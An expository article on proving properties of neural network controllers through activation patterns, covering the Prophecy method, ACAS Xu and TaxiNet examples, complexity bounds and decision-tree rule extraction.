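# Formal guarantees from activation-pattern analysis of neural network controllers

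## Neural network controllers, activation patterns and output tolerances

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, which engineers set by training it on examples instead of writing its rules by hand. Some experimental vehicles use such a function for steering. The network either picks the manoeuvre itself or estimates the vehicle's position, which ordinary software then uses to steer. Nobody wrote down the steps that lead from input to output, so the usual checks on safety-critical software, which start from a written specification, are hard to apply. In activation-pattern analysis, an analyst runs the network on many recorded inputs, notes which internal units are on and which are off, and looks for combinations that go with acceptable outputs. Each combination gives a candidate statement to check, such as "whenever these units are off, the estimated position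 lies within ten metres of the centre line". For some networks and statements, a program can then prove the statement for every input in a region, including inputs that nobody recorded.

*Property Inference for Deep Neural Networks* (Gopinath, Converse and colleagues, 2019), by a group from NASA's Ames Research Center, Carnegie Mellon, the University of Texas at Austin and Google, introduced the method and tried it on a classifier of handwritten digits and on a network that advises drones how to avoid collisions. The work is part of SafeDNN, a project of NASA's Robust Software Engineering group. In 2021 some of the same people worked with Boeing on a network that locates an aircraft on a taxiway, and *Case Study*, by Kadron, Gopinath and colleagues, reported the method's first use on a network that outputs measurements instead of categories. By then the method was called Prophecy. The early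 implementation was a prototype, and users had to edited its code for each new kind of rule and call the proving program by hand. *Prophecy* (Gopinath, Păsăreanu and Usman, 2025) describes a public version that runs from the command line, calls the prover itself and accepts numeric thresholds as well as on and off. It was demonstrated on 17 April 2026 at ICSE, a software engineering conference in Rio de Janeiro, where Gopinath, Păsăreanu and Usman (2026), in *Prophecy*, also presented results on large vision-language models.

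### Neurons, on and off

A feed-forward network passes data through a sequence of layers without loops, so each layer's output is the next layer's input. *Verification of Neural Networks* (Bollig, 2026) defines a layer by a weight matrix A, a bias vector b and an activation function f. Given an input vector x, the layer computes f(Ax + b). Each neuron corresponds to one row of A. It multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the products and a bias, and applies the activation function to the sum. The layers between input and output are called hidden layers. In a fully connected (or dense) layer, every neuron takes input from the whole previous layer. A convolutional layer applies the same small set of weights to every patch of an image.

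The definitions of on and off depend on the activation function. The most common one in this field is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which returns max(0, s) for a weighted sum s, so positive sums pass unchanged and all others become zero. A ReLU neuron is on when its output is above zero and off when it is zero.

*Fast and Accurate Deep Network Learning by Exponential Linear Units (ELUs)* (2015) introduced the exponential linear unit, or ELU. An ELU also passes positive sums unchanged, but for a negative sum s it returns α(eˢ − 1), where α is a positive constant, so the output levels off at −α as s falls. Kadron and colleagues count an ELU neuron as off when its value is zero or below. Unlike a ReLU neuron, which contributes nothing to the next layer when it is off, an ELU neuron that is off still passes on a negative number that varies with the input, so knowing that it is off constrains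 the output much less.

Gopinath and colleagues use a network small enough to work through by hand, with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, two hidden layers of two ReLU neurons each, and two outputs. The outputs are scores for two categories, and the network chooses the category with the higher score. All biases are zero. The two neurons of the first hidden layer compute the sums x₁ − x₂ and x₁ + x₂. For the input (1, −1) these are 2 and 0, so the first neuron is on and the second is off. The second hidden layer computes 0.5·2 − 0.2·0 = 1 and −0.5·2 + 0.1·0 = −1. The ReLU turns the −1 into 0, so again the first neuron is on and the second is off. The outputs are 1 and −1, so the network chooses the first category.

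An activation pattern is a statement that certain neurons are on and certain others are off, with the rest left free. For example, a pattern might state that the first neuron of the first hidden layer is on and the second is off. The inputs (1, −1) and (0, −1) satisfy this pattern, but (1, 0) does not, because both sums are then 1 and both neurons are on.

### Networks that command and networks that estimate

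ACAS Xu is the version for unmanned aircraft of ACAS X, a family of collision-avoidance systems under development by the US Federal Aviation Administration. It works from seven quantities:

- the distance to the intruding aircraft
- the angle at which the intruder lies
- the intruder's heading relative to the drone's own
- the drone's speed
- the intruder's speed
- the time until the two lose vertical separation
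- the previous advisory

It uses these to issue one of five advisories: clear of conflict, weak left, weak right, strong left or strong right. A weak turn is 1.5 degrees per second and a strong turn is 3 degrees per second.

The reference version looks up its answers in a table. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) reports that the table takes over 2 gigabytes, a concern for certified avionics hardware, while an array of 45 networks trained to approximate it takes less than 3 megabytes. The previous advisory and the time to loss of vertical separation determine which of the 45 networks is used, and the other five quantities are its inputs. The network returns five scores, so even here a little ordinary code is needed to pick the advisory with the lowest score.

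Each table also gives a reference answer at every point of its grid, which has nearly 90 million points. Boniol, Brunel and colleagues (2026), in *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams*, compared five of the networks with the tables point by point. The networks agreed with the tables at 92 to 99 per cent of the points where the tables advise no manoeuvre, but at only 57 to 70 per cent of those where they advise a turn. A proof about an ACAS Xu network therefore applies to an approximation that is least accurate where a turn is needed, and it does not transfer to the certified tables.

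TaxiNet, Boeing's experimental taxiing network, takes a camera image and returns two estimates: the cross-track error, which is the aircraft's distance in metres from the centre line, and the heading error, which is its angle to that line in degrees. In *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (2020), the camera sits on the right wing and faces forward, and a handwritten controller turns the two estimates into a steering angle. Such a controller can be as simple as φ = −0.74p − 0.44θ, the steering law that *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (2021) uses for a related taxiing network, where p is the estimated cross-track position and θ is the estimated heading error. The aircraft then moves, the camera takes another picture, and the process repeats in a closed loop. Kadron and colleagues call TaxiNet ACT,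 for Autonomous Center line Tracking.

TinyNet does the same job with a much smaller network. Julian, Lee and Kochenderfer (2020), in *Validation of Image-Based Neural Network Controllers through Adaptive Stress Testing*, designed it with as few ReLUs as they could while keeping the estimates accurate, partly so that a solver could check it quickly. Most of the reduction happens before the network runs, in ordinary code that crops out the sky and the aircraft's nose, converts the picture to grey, resizes it to 128 by 256 pixels and divides it into 128 squares. The code averages the 16 brightest pixels in each square, then shifts the 128 averages so that their mean is 0.5. Anything proved about TinyNet therefore applies directly to these 128 numbers, not to the original picture.

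| | ACAS Xu (one of 45) | TaxiNet | TinyNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 5 sensor quantities | colour image, 360 × 200 pixels | 128 brightness values |
| Layers | 6 hidden layers of 50 neurons | 24 in all, including 5 convolutional layers and dense layers of 100, 50 and 10 neurons | hidden layers of 16, 8 and 8 neurons |
| Activation function | ReLU | ELU | ReLU |
| Output | 5 scores, lowest wins | distance and angle | distance and angle |

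Julian and colleagues describe TinyNet's first hidden layer as convolutional, while Kadron and colleagues describe it as fully connected. Their neuron counts match, and any convolution is equivalent to a fully connected layer in which many weights are zero, so the discrepancy need not cause problems for a solver.

A network that makes estimates can also be converted into one that issues commands. Julian and colleagues compute a rudder command as 0.015 times the estimated distance plus 0.008 times the estimated angle. They merge this formula with the network's last layer, which is possible because both are linear, and the merged network outputs rudder commands directly. A rule about the distance estimate would have to be restated before it applied to the merged network.

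### Rules, correctness and output range

A rule has the form "if this pattern holds, the output has this property", where the pattern is the precondition and the property is the postcondition. If F is the network, σ the pattern and P the property, the rule means that σ(x) implies P(F(x)) for all inputs x. For a network that chooses among categories, the natural postcondition is that it chooses a particular one. In the hand-worked network above, if the first neuron is on and the second is off, the network chooses the first category. For ACAS Xu, a typical postcondition is that "clear of conflict" has the lowest score.

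TaxiNet outputs measurements, so an analyst must first define an acceptable output as a yes-or-no condition. For example, Kadron and colleagues extracted the rule that if neurons 33, 53, 64, 67 and 71 in TaxiNet's 100-neuron dense layer are all off, the distance estimate is within 1 metre of the true distance. The rule's support, the number of recorded inputs that satisfy the pattern, was 1,792 images. Large support makes a rule more believable, but the rule is a claim about all inputs, so it remains a conjecture until someone proves it.

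That postcondition is a correctness property. With y₀ for the estimated distance, y₁ for the estimated angle and a star for the true value, the 2021 study's version reads

|y₀ − y₀*| ≤ 1 m and |y₁ − y₁*| ≤ 5°.

The tolerances of 1 metre and 5 degrees are fairly demanding for this network. In *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023) measured mean absolute errors of 1.185 metres and 7.86 degrees for a TaxiNet model on 11,108 images. Both errors exceed the tolerances, so a rule that reliably identified the accurate cases would be useful.

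The other kind of postcondition in the 2021 study is an output-range property:

|y₀| ≤ 10 m and |y₁| ≤ 90°.

Kadron and colleagues call this a safety property because the limits come from runway dimensions. "Output range" is a more exact name, since the condition limits only the network's estimate of the aircraft's position. Being in range neither implies nor follows from being within tolerance of the true position. If the aircraft is 9 metres from the centre line and the network returns 0, the output is well within range but wrong by 9 metres. If the aircraft is 10.5 metres out and the network returns 10.2, the estimate is within tolerance but out of range.

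An engineer would rather prove correctness than an output range, but a solver needs the postcondition as a formula. Fixed limits are enough to state an output-range property, while a correctness property requires the true position for every image that could occur, which no formula gives. Bollig makes the same point about animal pictures, arguing that if we could write down exactly which images show a dog, we would probably not need a network to find them. Analysts can still test correctness on images with known positions, such as those from a simulator, but they can't prove it for unrecorded images because they have no true positions to compare the outputs with.

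The 2025 account of Prophecy shows a workaround on a network that predicts airfoil noise. Gopinath and colleagues extracted rules for an error below 0.192. For the proof, they used a different postcondition, which requires the output to lie in the interval between the smallest and largest values found among the training inputs that satisfy the pattern, widened by 0.192 at each end. A solver can check this postcondition, but it is weaker. If a pattern covers inputs whose true values differ widely, an output can be inside the interval and still be badly wrong.

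Later work also sets limits on the aircraft's actual position and heading, which are easy to confuse with the network's output range. Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, require the aircraft to stay within 8 metres of the centre line, so that it does not leave the taxiway, and within 35 degrees of the centre line's direction, because it would be hard to manoeuvre back from a larger angle. The closed-loop study from the same year and *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) use the same limits. The assumption-generation study notes that the aircraft can leave the safe range even though TaxiNet's outputs are normalised to lie within it.

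### Solvers and soundness

Given a network and a region of inputs, a solver tries to prove a rule by searching the region for an input that satisfies the pattern but violates the postcondition. If no such input exists, the solver returns "unsatisfiable" and the rule holds throughout the region. If it finds one, it returns "satisfiable" and gives the input as a counterexample. If it runs out of time, the rule is neither proved nor disproved. Reluplex, by Katz and colleagues, handles ReLU networks, and Marabou is a later solver from much of the same group. In 2021 Marabou could not handle TaxiNet's combination of convolutions and ELUs, so Kadron and colleagues used TinyNet for their proofs.

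A method is sound if it never reports a false statement as proved. A sound method may still fail to prove true statements, for example by timing out. Soundness is easier to establish for an algorithm than for its implementation. Katz and colleagues show that Reluplex's procedure is sound in exact arithmetic, but their program uses floating-point numbers for speed. It measures the accumulated rounding error at intervals and restores its equations when the error grows too large. They acknowledge that these safeguards increase confidence in the program's soundness but don't guarantee it.

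## What a fixed activation pattern determines about the output

To prove a rule, a solver has to cover infinitely many inputs at once. Activation patterns help because a ReLU neuron is linear both when it is on and when it is off, so a ReLU network bends only where some neuron switches between the two. If a pattern settles enough of the switches, what remains is ordinary linear arithmetic. ("Linear" here allows a constant term, as in 2x + 3. Mathematicians call such functions affine.)

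### Closed patterns and convex regions

A closed pattern is sufficient for this purpose because, for every neuron it mentions, it also fixes all the neurons that feed into that neuron, directly or through intermediate layers. Gopinath and colleagues proved the following theorem about closed patterns in 2019.

**Theorem.** Let σ be a closed pattern in a ReLU network. An input x satisfies σ if and only if it satisfies one linear inequality for each neuron in σ. The inequality is w·x + c > 0 if σ has the neuron on, and w·x + c ≤ 0 if σ has it off. Each neuron has its own vector w and number c, which depend on the network's weights and on σ, but not on x.

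The proof uses induction, layer by layer from the input, to show that each neuron N in σ has some w and c such that N(x) = ReLU(w·x + c) for every input x that satisfies σ.

In the first hidden layer this is just the definition of a ReLU neuron. Now take a neuron N in a later layer and suppose the claim holds for the layer before it. The weighted sum inside N is

a₁N₁(x) + … + aₚNₚ(x) + b,

where N₁ to Nₚ are the neurons that feed directly into N. Because σ is closed, it fixes every one of them. Those that are off output zero and drop out of the sum. Each one that is on has a positive output ReLU(wᵢ·x + cᵢ), which must therefore equal wᵢ·x + cᵢ. The sum becomes

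(Σ aᵢwᵢ)·x + (Σ aᵢcᵢ + b),

with both Σ running over the neurons that are on. This is again a linear expression in x, so the claim holds for N.

The inequalities follow because a ReLU neuron is on exactly when the expression inside it is positive. The converse can also be shown layer by layer. An input that satisfies the first-layer inequalities puts the first-layer neurons in the states σ specifies, which makes the second-layer expressions valid, and so on to the last neuron in σ.

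Each inequality keeps the inputs on one side of a flat boundary, and the inputs that satisfy all of them form a convex region, meaning that if two inputs lie in it, so does every point on the straight line between them. The induction step needs σ to be closed because if σ left some Nᵢ free, that neuron could switch within the region, and the sum inside N would change slope where it did.

The two-input network from the previous section provides a check. Its first-layer sums are x₁ − x₂ and x₁ + x₂, so the pattern "first neuron on, second off" corresponds to the region x₁ − x₂ > 0, x₁ + x₂ ≤ 0, which is a quarter of the plane. In that region the second layer computes 0.5(x₁ − x₂), which is positive, and −0.5(x₁ − x₂), which the ReLU turns into zero. The two output scores are then 0.5(x₁ − x₂) and −0.5(x₁ − x₂), so the network always chooses the first category. The pattern specifies the states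 of only two of the four hidden neurons, but in this network those determine the states of the other two.

### From a linear formula to a proof

In general, later neurons can still switch inside the region of a closed pattern. If the pattern fixes every neuron in the network, the same induction extends to the output, so F(x) = W·x + b throughout the region for a single matrix W and vector b.

An analyst can then decide whether a linear property of the output holds by solving linear programs, which are problems of maximising a linear expression over a region bounded by linear inequalities. Standard algorithms solve them in polynomial time, meaning the work grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. To check that an estimate y stays between −10 and 10, an analyst maximises y over the region and then maximises −y. If neither maximum exceeds 10, the property holds for every input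 in the region. If either does, the solver also returns an input that breaks the property.

Linear programs allow only "at least" and "at most" constraints, but a neuron is on only when its sum is strictly above zero, so the program also searches the boundary where the sum is exactly zero. This is harmless because a ReLU network's output is continuous. The same formula holds on the boundary, and an output that breaks the limit there also breaks it at points just inside.

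Bollig gives complexity results for checking linear constraints on a network's inputs and outputs. The check takes polynomial time if the network's only activation function is the identity, which returns its input unchanged. With ReLUs, searching for a violation is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. Fixing the whole activation pattern turns the ReLU problem into the identity problem, so the difficulty comes from the number of patterns to consider.

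Any input with an acceptable output therefore also yields a proved rule. Gopinath and colleagues take the input's full activation pattern, read off the output formula W·x + b, and add the constraint that this formula satisfy the postcondition. If the postcondition is convex, the result is a convex region of inputs, possibly tiny, where the network provably satisfies it.

### A steering example

Suppose a vehicle's offset e from its line is anywhere between −4 and 4, and a network with two hidden neurons computes a steering command u:

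h₁ = ReLU(e − 1)
h₂ = ReLU(−e − 1)
u = −2h₁ + 2h₂

The correct command is −e and the tolerance is 1. The error is u − (−e) = u + e, so the correctness property is |u + e| ≤ 1.

Neuron h₁ is on when e is above 1, and h₂ is on when e is below −1. Two neurons allow four patterns, but no offset is both above 1 and below −1, so both neurons can never be on together. The other three patterns divide up the interval:

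| h₁, h₂ | Offsets | Command u | u + e | Largest error | Within tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| off, off | −1 ≤ e ≤ 1 | 0 | e | 1, at e = ±1 | always |
| on, off | 1 < e ≤ 4 | −2e + 2 | 2 − e | 2, at e = 4 | only up to e = 3 |
| off, on | −4 ≤ e < −1 | −2e − 2 | −2 − e | 2, at e = −4 | only down to e = −3 |

When h₁ and h₂ are both off, the network does not steer. The vehicle is then within 1 of its line, so the correct command is no larger than 1 and not steering is within tolerance. This proves the rule "if h₁ and h₂ are off, the command is within tolerance" for every offset in the range.

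The corresponding rule for "h₁ on, h₂ off" is false. Checking it takes two linear programs because the error can be too large in either direction. Over the region, 2 − e never exceeds 1, which the rule allows, but e − 2 reaches 2 at e = 4, where the network commands −6 and the correct command is −4. The network is correct at e = 2 and overcorrects increasingly as e grows. The pattern fixes the formula for the command, but that formula is inaccurate at large offsets. Adding the condition e ≤ 3 to the pattern makes the rule true. An analyst who learned the original rule from recordings with no offset beyond 3 would have seen no exceptions to it.

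A correctness property can be proved for the example but not for TaxiNet, because the example's correct command has a formula, −e, that is linear in the input. *Bounding the Complexity of Formally Verifying Neural Networks* (Ferlez and Shoukry, 2021) makes the general point that, once the network is linear on a region, checking a linear condition on the input and output together is essentially the same problem as checking one on the output alone.

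### Patterns in a single layer

A layer pattern constrains neurons in one internal layer and leaves all earlier neurons free, so the theorem does not apply to it directly unless that layer is the first. Gopinath and colleagues therefore split the pattern into cases. If k neurons feed into the ones it constrains, those k neurons have 2ᵏ possible on/off settings. Adding each setting to the layer pattern gives a closed pattern, whose region is convex or empty. Every input that satisfies the layer pattern satisfies exactly one of these closed patterns, so the layer pattern's region is the union of theirs.

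In the two-input network, the layer pattern "first neuron of the second layer on, second neuron off" includes the whole quarter-plane from before and part of the region where both first-layer neurons are on. That part contains the input (1, 0), which the earlier pattern excluded. The network assigns inputs in both pieces to the first category.

A single-layer pattern can have more support than a closed pattern, meaning that it covers more recorded inputs. For one of the ACAS Xu networks, Gopinath and colleagues had 384,221 recorded inputs, and a single pattern in the fifth hidden layer, for the advisory "clear of conflict", covered 109,417 of them. When they split part of this pattern into closed patterns, 5,532 inputs gave 3,600 rules, or about one and a half inputs per rule. They proved all 3,600 rules, but had to narrow the layer pattern twice before they could prove it. The support of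 109,417 is therefore for the original layer pattern, not the narrower one they proved.

Results on their network for handwritten digits show the same contrast. One closed pattern for the digit 9 fixed all ten neurons in each of ten layers and matched a single image, while a layer pattern for the digit 0 fixed six neurons of the seventh layer and matched 5,333 images. Closed patterns match more images if they end at an early layer. One for the digit 6 fixed the first layer and one neuron of the second, and it matched 3,904 images.

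When a pattern leaves some neurons unfixed, the inputs that satisfy it may not form a convex set. Suppose the steering network had another neuron, h₃ = ReLU(h₁ + h₂ − 1), in a second layer. It is on when e is above 2 or below −2, meaning that the vehicle is far from its line on either side. That is a sensible thing for a network to represent, but the offsets −3 and 3 turn h₃ on while their midpoint, 0, does not. One linear program over the offsets cannot describe that set, so an analyst has to check the two pieces separately. In a deep network, there may be an enormous number of pieces.

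Sometimes a rule can be proved without checking each piece separately. A layer pattern still defines a convex set of values at its own layer, and the rest of the network may be simple. With the second-layer pattern in the two-input network, the scores are v and −v, where v is the positive output of the neuron that is on, so the first category wins whatever the first layer's values are. This shortcut is sound, but it can fail to prove a true rule because it also covers combinations of layer values that no input produces.

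Using a layer close to the output makes such arguments easier and raises support, but Gopinath and colleagues warn that a pattern too close to the output may cover every input with the desired output and so explain nothing. They report that a later version of their method keeps the same geometry when numeric thresholds replace on/off conditions. Once the earlier neurons are fixed, a neuron's sum is linear in the input, so a condition such as "output at least 5" adds one more linear inequality.

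### How many regions there are

Since each of n neurons is either on or off, there are 2ⁿ conceivable full patterns. That is 4 for the steering network, about 4.3 billion for TinyNet's 32 hidden neurons, and about 2 × 10⁹⁰ for the 300 in an ACAS Xu network. Most of these patterns usually match no input, like "on, on" in the steering example.

For a network with one hidden layer, the reason is geometric. Each neuron switches at a hyperplane, the flat boundary where its weighted sum is zero: a point if there is one input, a line if there are two, a plane if there are three. Ferlez and Shoukry use a classical bound, which is that N hyperplanes cut a space of d dimensions into at most

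C(N, 0) + C(N, 1) + … + C(N, d)

regions, where C(N, k) is the number of ways to choose k things out of N. For the steering network, with two neurons and one input, this gives 1 + 2 = 3. The first hidden layer of an ACAS Xu network has 50 neurons and five inputs, so at most 2,369,936 of its roughly 10¹⁵ conceivable patterns can occur.

The saving depends on having fewer inputs than neurons. TinyNet has 128 inputs and only 16 neurons in its first layer, so the bound there is 2ᴺ again. Any reduction has to come from the images themselves, since taxiway pictures presumably fill only a small part of the space of 128 brightness values. Kadron and colleagues extracted TinyNet patterns from 51,462 images, which can produce at most about one in 83,000 of the conceivable full patterns.

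In deeper networks, a later neuron's boundary bends wherever it meets an earlier neuron's boundary, and the largest possible number of regions grows exponentially with depth. *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns* (Hanin and Rolnick, 2019) proves that for random weights, under mild conditions, the average number of regions per unit volume of input space is at most (TN)ᵈ/d!, a formula that does not include depth. Here N is the total number of neurons, d is the number of inputs (no more than N), and T is a constant that does not grow with N.

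They explain this by noting that, to create many regions, a neuron has to switch on and off repeatedly as the input moves, so its sum must cross zero many times. That requires either very steep slopes or precise coordination between neurons, and neither is likely in a freshly initialised network or easy to learn.

The theorem excludes networks with shared weights, including those with convolutional layers, and nothing guarantees that its constant stays small during training. The evidence for trained networks is experimental. Hanin and Rolnick trained fully connected networks on handwritten digits and counted the regions on two-dimensional slices through the input space. The count started near N²/2, dipped slightly, then recovered, and never grew exponentially.

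If Nᵈ/d! is a reasonable estimate for an ACAS Xu network, the network has around 20 billion regions. That is far fewer than 10⁹⁰, but at one millisecond per region, going through them once would still take almost eight months.

### The cost of going through all of them

Testing all 2ᴺ patterns to find the possible ones would cancel the saving, so Ferlez and Shoukry use a known algorithm that lists the regions of N hyperplanes in d dimensions without testing every combination. Its running time is on the order of d·Nᵈ⁺¹/d! times the time needed to solve one linear program. For each region, they work out the network's linear formula and then solve one linear program for each limit on the output.

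Ferlez and Shoukry prove that, for a network with one hidden layer, the total computation is polynomial in the number of neurons if everything else about the problem stays fixed, but exponential in the number of inputs. Doubling the neurons of a network with two inputs is therefore practical, but adding inputs soon makes the computation impractical. In their experiments, enumeration time grew almost exactly in proportion to the number of regions.

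Ferlez and Shoukry prove a similar result for two-level lattice networks, which compute the maximum of several minimums of linear functions. Such a network can represent any continuous function made of finitely many linear pieces, so it could in principle replace an ordinary deep ReLU network. But they point out that the translation can make the network exponentially larger, so a running time that is polynomial in the size of the lattice network may still be exponential in the size of the original. Neither theorem applies directly to ACAS Xu or TinyNet.

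Newer work covers ordinary deep networks and leaves little hope for a better general method. Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025), in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*, start from a worst-case count on the order of n^(hd) regions for h hidden layers of at most n neurons each. For the ACAS Xu dimensions, this is 50³⁰, or roughly 10⁵¹. They prove that going through all the regions is essentially the best possible method in the worst case, assuming the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely used conjecture that certain logic puzzles cannot be solved in less than exponential time. Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks*, proved that even counting the regions is NP-hard for networks with a single hidden layer.

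These statements apply to the worst network of a given size. A particular trained network may be much easier to analyze, and a solver does not have to visit every region if it can rule out many at once. A rule further reduces the solver's work because its activation pattern excludes every conflicting region.

### Why ELU networks are different

Hanin and Rolnick show that the regions are convex for any activation function made of straight pieces, not only the ReLU. One example is the leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative sums by a small constant instead of replacing them with zero. The theorem does not cover TaxiNet's ELU, which is curved for negative sums.

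Replacing ReLU with ELU doesn't change the regions in the first hidden layer. An ELU neuron's output is positive exactly when its input sum is, so the neuron still switches at a hyperplane. The induction fails at the next layer because it requires neurons that are off to contribute nothing. An ELU neuron that is off contributes aα(exp(w·x + c) − 1) to the next sum, where a is the weight on its output. That sum is no longer linear in x, so its boundary is curved and the region behind it need not be convex. Only a pattern with every neuron on is guaranteed to give a linear formula.

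Replacing the ReLUs in the steering network with ELUs, with α = 1, shows the effect. When both neurons are off, the command is no longer zero but

u = 2exp(−e − 1) − 2exp(e − 1).

At e = 1 this is about −1.73, an error of 0.73. The rule for "off, off" still happens to hold, because u + e falls steadily as e rises, so the error is largest at the ends of the interval. But proving it now takes calculus, and a linear program can't use the exact formula.

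It is unclear whether an exact method exists for every question about networks with exponentials. Bollig shows that for a family of activation functions that includes the sigmoid and the hyperbolic tangent, the general verification problem is equivalent to Tarski's exponential function problem, which asks whether some algorithm can decide every statement about the real numbers built from addition, multiplication and exponentials. The ELU is not in that family, but its definition uses only those operations, so an algorithm for Tarski's problem would also handle ELU networks. Macintyre and Wilkie showed that such an algorithm exists if Schanuel's conjecture, a statement in number theory, is true, and Berarducci and Gallinaro (2026) give a new route to this result in *On the elementary theory of the real exponential field*.

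This matters less for engineering purposes. *DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem* (2023) cites a result that computing the range of a network's output up to a small permitted error is NP-complete for both smooth activation functions, such as the sigmoid, and piecewise-linear ones. An analyst who accepts slightly loose limits can also enclose the ELU's curve between straight lines and return to linear inequalities. The proof then covers every function between the lines, including the ELU itself, but it may fail even when the rule is true.

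## Extracting patterns and sorting them by output tolerance

There are far too many candidate rules to try proving each one. Each neuron in a pattern can be on, off or free, so TaxiNet's 100-neuron dense layer alone allows 3¹⁰⁰ patterns, or about 5 × 10⁴⁷. The usual approach is to use recorded data to find candidates. Gopinath and colleagues did this in 2019 with decision trees, a standard machine-learning method that sorts examples through a series of yes-or-no tests.

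### From recordings to rules

The analyst picks a layer of the trained network, a property of the output and a dataset of inputs, and then works through six steps:

1. Run the network on every input and record which neurons in the layer are on.
2. Label each input "yes" if the output has the property and "no" if it doesn't.
3. Fit a decision tree that predicts the label from the neurons' states.
4. Collect the conditions along each path from the root of the tree to a leaf, and keep the path only if its leaf is pure, meaning that all the recorded inputs that end there have the same label.
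5. Rank the resulting patterns by support.
6. Test them on held-out data, meaning inputs that played no part in fitting the tree.

The tree starts with all the inputs in one group. The learner tries splitting the group on each neuron and keeps the split that best separates the labels, then does the same within each subgroup. For the 384,221 ACAS Xu inputs mentioned earlier, Gopinath and colleagues needed only about 45 seconds per layer and got 25 patterns in total. When a network chooses among categories, as the ACAS Xu network does, the tree can predict the category directly, so a single tree gives patterns for every advisory.

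Their small example uses the two-input network from the previous sections, with the property "the network chooses the first category":

| Input | First neuron | Second neuron | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, −1) | on | off | yes |
| (1, −1) | on | off | yes |
| (1, 0) | on | on | yes |
| (4, 3) | on | on | no |
| (0, 1) | off | on | no |

The pattern "first on, second off" leads to a pure leaf with a support of 2, and the rule is true. The leaf for "on, on" holds one "yes" and one "no", so the method discards it.

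A different learner could get a different rule from the same table. The 2025 version of Prophecy uses the tree classifier in the Python library scikit-learn. By default, this classifier scores splits by Gini impurity, the chance that two random draws from a group have different labels. Splitting on the first neuron leaves an average impurity of 0.30, and splitting on the second leaves 0.27, so this learner would start with the second. Both inputs that leave the second neuron off have the label "yes", so it would stop splitting that group and return the shorter pattern "second neuron off". That pattern is just as pure, but the rule is false because the input (−1, 0) turns both neurons off, which makes both scores zero, and neither category wins.

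Step 6 computes a pattern's precision, which is the share of inputs satisfying the pattern that have the property, and its recall, which is the share of inputs with the property that satisfy the pattern. *Ensembles-based Feature Guided Analysis* (Formica, Zanenga and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with 4,000 inputs that have the property and 3,203 that don't. If 2,900 of the first group and 31 of the second satisfy a pattern, its precision is 2,900/2,931, or 98.9 per cent, and its recall is 2,900/4,000, or 72.5 per cent. A pure leaf has 100 per cent precision on the training data by construction, so only its precision on held-out data is informative.

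### What the tolerance, the thresholds and the layer change

For TaxiNet, the analyst labels an image "yes" if the estimated distance is within the tolerance of 1 metre from the true distance. The label does not record the size of the error, so errors of 5 and 95 centimetres get the same label, as do errors of 1.05 and 9 metres.

The tolerance affects which rules the tree can find for the steering network, whose largest error is 2. With a tolerance of 2, every offset gets the label "yes" and the tree has nothing to separate. With a tolerance of 1, "both neurons off" gives a true rule. With a tolerance of 0.5, each of the three possible on/off patterns covers both good and bad offsets, so a well-sampled dataset gives no pure leaf.

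Boeing supplied the TaxiNet tolerances. For the airfoil-noise network, Gopinath and colleagues set the tolerance to the network's mean absolute error on the training data. This conveniently gives a mix of labels, but this tolerance reflects how well the network performs rather than how much error the application can withstand.

Now suppose an analyst with a tolerance of 1 has recorded only four offsets above 1. The last row of this table shows an offset that the recordings miss:

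| Offset e | Value of h₁ | Command u | Correct command | Error | Within tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.5 | −1 | −1.5 | 0.5 | yes |
| 2 | 1 | −2 | −2 | 0 | yes |
| 2.5 | 1.5 | −3 | −2.5 | 0.5 | yes |
| 3 | 2 | −4 | −3 | 1 | yes |
| 4 (not recorded) | 3 | −6 | −4 | 2 | no |

In all four recordings, h₁ is on, h₂ is off and the command is within tolerance. The pattern "h₁ on, h₂ off" is therefore pure, with a support of 4, even though the rule is false beyond e = 3. Testing on held-out data from the same range of offsets won't reveal this, because the rule's precision is 100 per cent between e = 1 and e = 3.

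Suppose the analyst adds a recording at e = 3.5, where the error is 1.5. The leaf is no longer pure, and on/off conditions give no rule for these offsets. A numeric threshold on h₁ can recover a rule for part of the leaf. h₁ is at most 2 in the good recordings and 2.5 in the bad one, and scikit-learn places the threshold halfway between them, at 2.25. The new rule, "if h₁ is on but at most 2.25, and h₂ is off, the command is within tolerance", is nearly right but still fails for offsets between 3 and 3.25. More recordings near the limit would shrink this range.

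Thresholds also make overfitting easier, because the tree can split a numeric neuron between any two neighbouring recorded values but an on/off neuron in only one way.

The choice of layer can matter as much. The second-layer neuron h₃ from the previous section is off exactly when the offset is between −2 and 2, and the command is within tolerance at all those offsets. The rule "if h₃ is off, the command is within tolerance" is therefore true. It uses only one neuron and covers twice the range of "h₁ and h₂ off". Gopinath and colleagues recommend using dense layers near the output, where they expect to find most of the logic behind a decision.

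### The TaxiNet patterns

Kadron and colleagues had 13,885 images with known positions. They fitted separate trees for three properties (distance within 1 metre, angle within 5 degrees, and both together), at each of TaxiNet's three hidden dense layers and at all three combined. They found 396 patterns for correct behaviour and 418 for incorrect behaviour with a support of at least 10. They found no patterns for the output-range property, because the model's code already keeps the outputs within the limits, so there were no violations for a tree to learn from.

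The rule quoted earlier, in which five neurons are off, is one of the 396 and has a support of 1,792, or 13 per cent of the images. One of the patterns for a distance error above 1 metre has neurons 20 and 53 on and neurons 15, 25, 29, 49 and 95 off. Neuron 53 is off in the first pattern and on in the second. Patterns for incorrect behaviour cover fewer images, with a largest support of 403 for distance and 558 for angle.

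Kadron and colleagues could not prove these rules, so they checked the patterns on 2,777 test images. They describe the precision of the patterns for correct behaviour as very good, and that of the patterns for incorrect behaviour as above 70 per cent. A warning based on a pattern for incorrect behaviour could therefore be false up to three times in ten. These figures are for the patterns with the best F1 score, which combines precision and recall, on the same test images. Selecting patterns on the images used to evaluate them tends to inflate their measured precision.

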